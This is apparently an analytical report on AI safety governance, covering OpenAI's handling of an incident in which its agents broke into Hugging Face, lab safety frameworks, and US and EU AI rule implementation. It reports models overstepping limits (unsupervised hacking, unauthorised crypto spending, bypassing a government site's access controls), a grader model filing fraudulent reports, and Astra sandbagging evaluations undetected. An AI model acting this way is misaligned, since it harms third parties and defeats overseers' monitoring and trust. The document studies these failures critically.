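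This explanation is largely right for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI divided tasks as a bureaucracy does, but its later reforms imply that it had no clear rules about which observations a team had to report, whom to tell, or who could stop a test. The offices Weber described at least keep written files that colleagues can consult. The CDC's failure with its test kits in 2020 had a similar cause. Haste made the problem worse at OpenAI, because people who cannot keep up with their own tests will not spend time describing a strange observation to another team.

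Haste was less of a factor in Australia. OpenAI's email sat in an inbox that was checked daily, and a team then verified the flaw step by step. There was plenty of procedure, but it was meant for a different kind of message. More steps would have slowed the notice further, while an instruction to telephone the minister's office about any actual break-in would have saved about a week.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records, to protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them safely. OpenAI has a serious objection to the last demand, because it uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If it stopped them entirely, it would know less about its models' dangers. But the attorneys general were asking for a pause, and they put the burden of proof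 on the people who wanted to go ahead, as Thiokol's engineers had expected in 1986.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI accepted much of the criticism. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to it. It paused reinforcement learning for the models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. Its post does not give the rules themselves, so outsiders cannot judge whether whoever can stop a test is also under pressure to finish it.

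OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This is the best of the reforms because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the on-call staff looked for a reason to stop the test and did not find one. Under the new rule they would have needed a reason to let it continue, and they would have had none, because the alert was genuine. OpenAI has not yet automated the pause, so a tired engineer on a Saturday still has to stop the activity, but does not first have to prove that the danger is real.

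However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and someone has to decide which those are. If pauses are frequent and expensive, there will be pressure to rate alerts as less severe. For six flights in a row, NASA's managers waived a formal bar on launching with damaged O-rings. An automated alert also has to trigger the rule, whereas the warning in late May came from people. How warnings from people are handled depends on escalation rules that OpenAI has not published.

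OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the estimate is probably a little optimistic. While investigating the breach, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, so they will naturally do well on that case, and the next incident may look different. According to Nolan, OpenAI has also found that the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, so the same monitoring may catch less in future.

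### Deadlines for disclosure

On 16 September, after the embarrassment over the wiki, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Any employee may now flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

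The right to flag a case is valuable. If the employees who knew about the wiki had been able to start a formal review, someone would have had to record a decision not to publish. But the appeal goes to the company's leadership, and the employees had complained of pressure from executives. The procedure is also voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or withhold a case.

A third track, for larger investigations, takes longer and will generally apply to complex cases that involve other organisations. Fried and Sabin give no fixed deadline for it. OpenAI has a good reason to delay publication in these cases, because describing a flaw before it is repaired helps criminals, but that is no reason to delay a private notice to the system's owner. The Medicare breach would presumably have gone on this track, so the six- and twelve-day limits would not have helped Services Australia.

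By the middle of October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases under this procedure and earlier ones, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In the most recent, on 6 October, a model OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI disclosed the incident within ten days, which suggests that the procedure can work quickly when staff notice a problem quickly.

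Most of the other cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four that it added that week had all happened in June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission on 26 June, the day before the alert that the on-call staff decided not to act on. OpenAI found this case in September. A deadline that starts when somebody flags a case cannot shorten this kind of delay. OpenAI says it has now extended monitoring to all training and evaluation, which might help it find cases sooner.

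OpenAI rated two of the four cases critical. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another model graded its work, did not consistently treat this as a problem, and marked some of the answers correct. OpenAI's report does not name the government, and the company did not immediately answer when Forlini asked which website it was.

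## The published safety frameworks of AI labs

Well before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to stop developing any model that could carry out certain cyberattacks without human help, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

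Labs have a good reason to write such rules early, because people can think more clearly about a dangerous model before they have built it than in the week before its release. Thiokol's engineers would have been in a much stronger position in 1986 if a written rule had already forbidden launches below 53°F.

### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

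| Capability | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological weapon without human intervention |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
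| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and add any safeguards it needs before release | Add safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified what they must be |

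Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It does not have to follow the test scores, and it can ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report covers how it could cause severe harm, what would prevent this and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or adding new ones.

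The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's members and may decide without them. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The rule has some logic, because withholding a capability protects fewer people once criminals can get it elsewhere, but it also makes OpenAI's minimum standard depend partly on its least careful rival.

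### Anthropic's reports and goals

Anthropic's first framework also matched capability levels with safeguards, and the company promised to pause training if it could not provide them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, relies more on disclosure. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's part includes regular Risk Reports on its models and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals.

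Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) reads like a long legal argument. It claims, for instance, that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is low, and lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of these reports. According to Anthropic, the Trust must also approve the reviewers.

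Some of the roadmap's goals are more demanding than others. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on data retention, but a team can meet goals like these through activity alone, whatever the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a better goal, which concerned the filters that stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had to find ways around these filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It reported in October that it had done so, almost three months early. This goal required a result, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

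### Rules for show

In a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because other people expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A company with a safety department looks responsible, which makes it easier to attract customers, staff and investors. But following the formal rules closely may get in the way of the work, so organisations tend to "decouple" the structure from the work, keeping the rules on paper while staff carry on much as before. They also avoid inspecting the work closely, since an inspection would reveal the gap between the rules and what staff do.

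*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting professor Michael Power, makes a related argument about audits in Britain, which had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could rarely judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for checking it. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could read. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure the public even when nobody knows whether they improve anything.

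AI labs have strong reasons to want this kind of legitimacy, but a framework adopted for appearances may still work, because staff may take it seriously or outsiders may hold the lab to it. It is symbolic compliance only if the lab would have built and released the same models in the same way without it.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a safety framework has changed what a lab does, because a careful lab might have added the same safeguards anyway. The best sign that a framework works is probably that it has made the lab do something expensive it would rather have avoided. It also helps if two people with the same evidence would agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if someone who gains nothing from a release can stop it.

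### What OpenAI's text commits it to

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined how firmly the framework binds OpenAI. The researchers used affordance theory, which studies how an object makes actions easier or harder for the people who use it. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They coded whether passages about the chief executive, the advisory group and the board committee allowed, encouraged, discouraged, requested, demanded or refused an action, with only demands and refusals leaving no way around them.

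They also compared OpenAI's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 categories. The framework requested some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. In the other 18, it only allowed OpenAI to evaluate the risk. It did not require evaluation in any category, and it allowed the chief executive to bypass evaluations and reject the advisory group's recommendations.

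The finding about the chief executive is sound, since OpenAI's text openly grants him these powers. The finding that nothing in the framework is a demand results more from the paper's method. Coggins and colleagues reason that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file", but so is every other company policy. They nevertheless code one passage in the same file as a refusal, the one that prevents the advisory group from blocking the chief executive. The count of categories also proves little, because the 24 include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, while OpenAI wrote this framework for catastrophes. They also write that Altman co-leads the board committee that oversees him, but he had left it in September 2024.

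Reading a framework cannot show how people use it. A chief executive who is allowed to ignore his advisers might never do so, and a lab with a much stricter framework might not follow it. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one framework and three decision-makers, and did not systematically examine how the framework interacts with politics and regulation.

### Drifting while following the rules

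Barkett and colleagues (2026) argue, more worryingly, that a lab could follow its framework perfectly and still become steadily less safe. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and argue that all four are present in AI labs.

| Mechanism | In earlier disasters | In AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA had a launch schedule to keep, and Boeing had to compete with Airbus | Labs compete with each other, and the United States with China, so people who urge caution have to prove their case |
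| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning safely with damaged O-rings | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with small faults informally, so nobody analysed them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | The FAA came to rely on Boeing's own staff | Labs write, apply and enforce their own frameworks |

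If a lab compares each new model only with the last one, every release may follow the rules, yet the tenth may carry a risk the lab would have rejected at the start. Barkett and colleagues therefore want labs to produce fresh evidence of safety for every generation of models. They also recommend that, before a release, staff imagine it has gone badly wrong and work out which decisions could have led to that.

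The paper acknowledges the weaknesses of its argument. Full evidence of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster, so the paper can show that conditions in the labs are consistent with drift, but not that it is happening. AI failures are harder to measure than a burnt O-ring, and AI labs are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. The paper also uses three disasters chosen for their good records, so the cases cannot show how often such drift ends badly.

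Part of their evidence for structural secrecy is that safety researchers have left the labs and complained publicly, but people who resign may not be typical. A case at OpenAI is better evidence. One team had a warning about escaping agents in May 2026, but the people who restarted the tests in July apparently did not have it.

### Testing the revisions

A lab that relaxes a rule may be normalising risk, or it may have learned that the rule was wrong. Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial way to tell which. If labs are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalising risk, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and exceptions for competition should become entrenched. Barkett and colleagues leave the test itself to future research, but a few revisions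 show how it might work.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision is a mixed case. OpenAI said it made the revision because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, and because more labs were producing advanced models. It added the exception for less careful rivals, replaced safety drills with continuous testing, and stopped tracking persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the last change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. All this looks like normalisation, but OpenAI also made AI research a separate category and added safeguards against models that misbehave inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, welcomed the attention to internal use but said the text was not "much of a commitment" because it did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

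Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 is harder to classify. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company said its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and a change made for that reason counts as learning. However, the new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and its separate recommendations for the industry suggest that Anthropic no longer promises to take every measure alone. GovAI, a research centre, thought on balance that a company should admit what it cannot do rather than leave promises in place that it will not keep. This is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also suggests that the old one made promises Anthropic could not keep.

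Anthropic issued four more versions by July. The April version gave the trust its powers over external review, which tightened the policy without any obvious competitive motive. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison alongside most new versions, so anyone can check what it has loosened.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework again. This clearly followed new safety information, namely the Hugging Face breach and signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, was exceptionally good at hacking. Axios]' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

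But bad news can also lead an organisation to loosen its rules. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal test showed that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors panicked and the bank collapsed. A researcher who looked only at timing would have counted the changed assumptions as learning.

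Timing is also weak evidence because so much happens in AI. Suppose that rivals' releases and important safety findings each arrive at random about once every 30 days, and that a revision counts as a response to anything in the 30 days before it. A revision on an arbitrary date would then have a 63 per cent chance of following a release, the same chance of following a finding, and a 40 per cent chance of following both. The dates of three or four revisions therefore cannot show whether labs were responding to rivals or to safety findings, so researchers would have to look mainly at what each revision changed.

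### The dispute over "Critical"

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, several critics argued that its models had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. The agents had worked unsupervised over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he admitted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) that the wording was open to dispute. The threshold requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents might not have used the most severe kind.

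A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out "novel strategies" against "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which supports the critics' case. But two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether the agents' strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The breach had also involved a more capable unreleased model, which the post does not name. OpenAI later said that Astra, which had played no part in the breach, was the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that it had not designated the unreleased model Critical, but OpenAI's posts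 on Astra do not explain why.

A similar dispute had arisen in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach High for cyberattacks. Critics said that OpenAI had failed to add the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework mentions such independence in its description of the risk, but the requirement itself, in the next column of the same table, does not include that condition. OpenAI's reading may fit the purpose of the rule, but the critics' reading fits the wording better. Complying would also have taken OpenAI time and money, and nobody outside the company could overrule its interpretation.

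### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI applied the framework more seriously to Astra. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Its separate pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face breach lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI probably would not have accepted these delays and the extra computing if it had wanted only to appear careful.

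Still, OpenAI did not quite follow its framework, which requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Some work on Astra continued throughout. OpenAI could reply that it had already met this condition by specifying stricter controls as soon as it saw the danger. On that reading, the halt can last no time at all, because OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still promising the update in mid-August.

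On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI had evidence for this judgement. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. In a test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent.

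It is not obvious whether 91.5 per cent is enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The same calculation for Sol gives more than 99 per cent. Astra's real risk is presumably lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. But the framework sets no threshold, so no result could have shown that the safeguards were inadequate.

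OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This matters because the framework depends on evaluations. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in ordinary tests. But it released its most dangerous model to date when one of its main checks on that model had become less reliable.

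*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises the same difficulty about pauses in general. Its literature search found almost nothing on the conditions a lab must meet before resuming work, apart from phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". The main exception was a set of graded standards for protecting a model from theft. Without a standard for resuming, when a pause ends depends largely on how long the company is willing to wait.

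### The Preparedness team

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July (covered in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied the report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. The Financial Times had described much the same division of work, so the disagreement is partly about whether three leaders who report to the same person count as a team.

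Specialists who sit with the engineers learn about problems sooner, and a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. But if nobody compares the warnings about different dangers, structural secrecy is more likely. OpenAI was still able to identify Astra as a Critical model in September, after the change, but Astra's hacking ability was unusually obvious, so this does not show that the new arrangement is better.

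The episode exposes a gap in the framework, which makes the chief executive responsible for providing resources but does not require a Preparedness team. OpenAI could have dissolved the team without breaking a rule or telling anyone. A lab can easily weaken a framework like this without changing its text, because it regulates models in detail but leaves the staff who assess them to the chief executive's discretion.

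### How much flexibility a lab needs

Labs do need some flexibility, because test scores can be too low or too high. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training and built a new test from 20 recent flaws. A rule tied to the first score would have become outdated. The rules for the 737 MAX had a similar weakness, since they relied on an old assumption about how quickly pilots react.

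Frequent revision is defensible for the same reason. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, nobody knew much about the models of 2026. A lab that never revised its framework would either ignore it or follow rules that no longer made sense. Anthropic is still adding to its rules, and plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

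Labs revise and interpret their rules when they have most to gain from leniency. Anthropic, for example, activated part of its policy in November 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to a Financial Times report cited by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). One remedy would be to judge each model by the rules in force when its training began, unless the new rules are stricter. Another would be to require outside approval for any change that loosens a rule. Either would let labs revise their rules as they learn, while preventing them from moving a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

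Kroll and colleagues doubt that better documents can do much by themselves. They warn against treating safety culture as a tool managers can install. Culture grows out of what an organisation rewards and who has power in it. Even appointing an official critic may achieve little. In experiments on group decisions, a person assigned to play devil's advocate had limited influence when the others knew the dissent was not genuine.

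They are probably right about culture, but their argument also supports having a framework. They write that permission to raise a concern is not enough, and that the organisation must have agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. A framework is a natural place to record such an agreement, but OpenAI's explicitly states that the advisory group cannot hold up a decision. Letting the group's objection block a release until the board's committee overrules it in writing would probably improve safety more than adding another threshold.

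## How governments have carried out their own AI rules

A law could stop AI labs from rewriting their own safety rules, but a government would have to carry it out, and that can be hard. Two large efforts to carry out AI rules have fallen well behind schedule. In the United States, presidents and Congress have told federal agencies how to manage the AI they use. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies and public bodies that supply or use AI.

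### Forty-five American requirements

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) identified 45 requirements in three legal texts: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In late 2022, they searched public records for evidence that agencies had met these requirements.

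The paper reports that fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements could be verified as carried out, but its detailed count puts the share at about a quarter. That count lists 11 requirements as carried out, seven as missed and 26 as impossible to confirm. These add up to 44, which is short of the full number of requirements, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Agencies may have met some of the 26 without announcing it, but they had met none of the four requirements in the 2020 Act that had deadlines.

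The 2020 order also told agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. An earlier survey had found AI at 49 of the agencies and offices that the order seemed to cover, and 23 of these (47 per cent) had no inventory. Some inventories had odd gaps. Customs and Border Protection listed several uses of AI but left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, even though the agency had a public website about that system.

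Under the 2019 order, agencies with regulatory powers had to publish plans for regulating AI. Only five of the 41 that the researchers checked had done so. The health department named 11 laws that gave it relevant powers. The Energy Department published a plan with "None" in every section, which looks like symbolic compliance.

The instructions were partly at fault, because an official could read them and sincerely believe that the duty belonged to somebody else. Neither order listed the agencies it covered, and when the researchers asked a member of the responsible committee, they got no answer. The guidance also did not specify whether an agency without any AI had to publish an empty inventory.

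Several agencies published an inventory or an explanation after the researchers released their findings in December 2022. GAO, Congress's auditor, still told 15 agencies to correct their inventories after a later review and found 12 behind on other AI requirements, according to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*.

### The rules since 2025

The current instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the Biden administration's memo but kept much of its structure. It orders agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", but it also requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a compliance plan every two years and, with a few exceptions, update its inventory of AI uses every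 year. The largest agencies also need an AI strategy and a governance board.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep it under human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. They had until April 2026 to do this or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and small pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them.

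Agencies now report much more than they did in 2022. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, 69 per cent more than the year before. But an inventory can grow without any change in what an agency does. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA's increase accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase.

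### How a suggestion becomes an order

Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, worries more about agencies that follow their instructions too strictly than about agencies that ignore them. She argues that guidance becomes more rigid as it passes down a hierarchy, until a sensible suggestion becomes an absurd command.

Pahlka's best example, in *Culture eats policy* (2023), is Raytheon, a defence contractor that was writing software for new GPS satellites and had to send data to stations on the ground. Instead of using a simple, standard method, Raytheon's engineers passed the data through a complicated component called an enterprise service bus, which made it arrive too late to be useful. They knew this was a bad idea, but their contract required it.

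Congress had asked only that each agency have a plan for its information technology. A White House council then wrote a 434-page plan for the whole government, which mentioned the component five times, always in charts of things that might be useful. The Defense Department drew on that plan to write its own, the Air Force drew on the Defense Department's, and the contract drew on the Air Force's. Everyone involved had tried to please the level above by being thorough, and by the time of the contract the component was compulsory.

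A small margin of safety at each level can add up to a large one. Suppose the White House wants extra checks on the riskiest 10 of every 100 uses of AI, and each of four offices below it widens the category by half to be sure of missing nothing. The checks apply to 15 uses after the first office's change, and to about 23, 34 and 51 after the next three. About half of all uses now need checks that were meant for a tenth of them, even though no office did anything extreme.

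Pahlka thinks officials add these margins because of how others judge them. Politicians hold them to account for results, sometimes in humiliating televised hearings, but cannot dismiss them or block their promotion. Auditors and inspectors check whether they followed the process, and a lapse can end a career. An official who skips a pointless step therefore takes a personal risk for other people's benefit. The FDA's reviewers had a similar reason for caution in 2020. Unlike Merton's officials, the ones Pahlka describes can obey a rule without valuing it for its own sake.

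The same thing happens with computer security. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, explains that federal law lists some 300 security measures, from which a competent team should choose the relevant ones. In practice, she says, managers routinely make teams carry out all 300, which takes time away from testing and leaves the software less secure. Many people must approve a launch and any of them can refuse, but most don't know enough to judge which measures matter. If ten people must agree to a shorter list and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

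These stories come from a practitioner who picked cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often guidance becomes compulsory, or how many break-ins the seemingly unnecessary measures prevented. But the GPS example is persuasive because a reader can follow the requirement from one document to the next and see where it became compulsory.

### The right to appeal against an address reader

An AI safeguard could become rigid in the same way. One principle of the 2020 executive order was that agencies' use of AI should be accountable, which hardly anyone would oppose. President Biden's October 2023 order led to more specific duties. By Pahlka's account, agencies had to consult the public, study whether a system treated groups fairly, let people opt out, and give them a way to appeal its decisions. Each department would then write its own guidance, and its offices would write theirs.

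At the end of this chain, the Postal Service might have to fill in a box marked "appeal procedure" for the machines that read handwritten addresses, a kind of AI it has used since the 1960s. Nobody needs a formal appeal when a machine misreads a house number, and it is hard to see how the sender of a letter could opt out. A sensible official would write "not applicable". But the reviewer's job is to check that every box has a proper answer, so the reviewer would return the form, and a cautious manager would switch the machines off until the form is complete.

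The form is invented, and the Postal Service example was a warning that Pahlka took from the law professor Nicholas Bagley and from Ho, one of the Stanford researchers. She also reports a real case in which, as guidance on AI began to circulate, an official in charge of a health data programme told researchers that certain programmes sending it data could not use "algorithms". An algorithm is any step-by-step method of calculation, so the ban would have ruled out most data analysis. The error disrupted the work before it was eventually corrected.

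Clearer drafting can help. OMB's draft guidance implied that an agency "must consider not deploying" a system after negative feedback from the public, and a nervous office might have let a single complaint stop a project. The final version explained that such feedback did not automatically end a system's use. The 2025 memo requires appeals only for high-impact AI, and only "when appropriate", so software that reads addresses should be exempt. But the law on computer security had also left room for judgement, so flexible wording may not be enough.

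### When superiors want speed

Since 2025, there has been more evidence of officials using too little caution than of the drift towards too much that Pahlka predicted. Around the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI, several agencies removed the "high-impact" label from some of their systems. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had decided were not high-impact, even though these belonged to categories presumed to be. Many explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that this wording could be a loophole, because AI often informs a person who then decides.

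Some of the agencies may have been right to remove the label. But once it brought burdensome duties, removing it became the easiest way to comply, much as English ambulance trusts could meet their target by reclassifying calls. About 12 per cent of reported uses still have the label. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register, lists 445 of them, and shows a reported appeal process for only 16 systems. Most agencies left the questions about safeguards blank. A blank does not prove that a safeguard is missing, but there should be fewer blanks if officials fear incomplete forms as much as Pahlka suggests.

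The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, is a clearer case. It published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and published its first in March 2026. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found in September that the agency had not finished an AI strategy or convened its governance board. The agency had also omitted from its inventory a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the project was not high-impact, even though it might flag a loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and was probably right, since Robodebt showed how much harm a wrong flag can do when staff treat it as proof.

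In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Pahlka's own explanation can account for this. If each level tries to please the one above, guidance will get stricter when superiors fear a scandal and looser when they want quick results. The Trump administration has pushed agencies to adopt AI with fewer restrictions, so an official who takes a system off the high-impact list is also pleasing a superior.

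### Europe's missing standards

In Europe, the problems began with technical standards. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The duties for general-purpose models, including reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025. The most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police. The makers' duties include managing risks, keeping records and protecting the systems against attack.

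The lawmakers described these duties in general terms and left the details to standards, as is normal in European product law. This keeps technical details out of legislation, which is slow to change. If a company follows an approved standard, authorities assume that it meets the duties the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". The company may prove compliance another way, but then it has to guess what the authorities will accept. The lawmakers set the starting dates for the duties before any of the standards existed.

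The European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked for standards in 2023, before the Act was final. This was sensible because standards take years to write, but the Commission later had to revise its request to fit the finished law. It could not ordinarily write the standards itself, because that was the job of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that CEN and CENELEC plan and publish the standards, and the Commission then reviews each one before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. Only a listed standard gives a company the presumption of conformity with the Act.

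CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee with hundreds of experts. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an AI standards group, attributes the delay to the complex subject, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for consensus on an unusually large and diverse committee. Reaching consensus takes time, but a standard that half the industry rejects would be of little use. Some of the Act's requirements also had no equivalent in existing international work, and the experts argued over working methods and who could take part.

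In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. If a draft did well in public consultation, they would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

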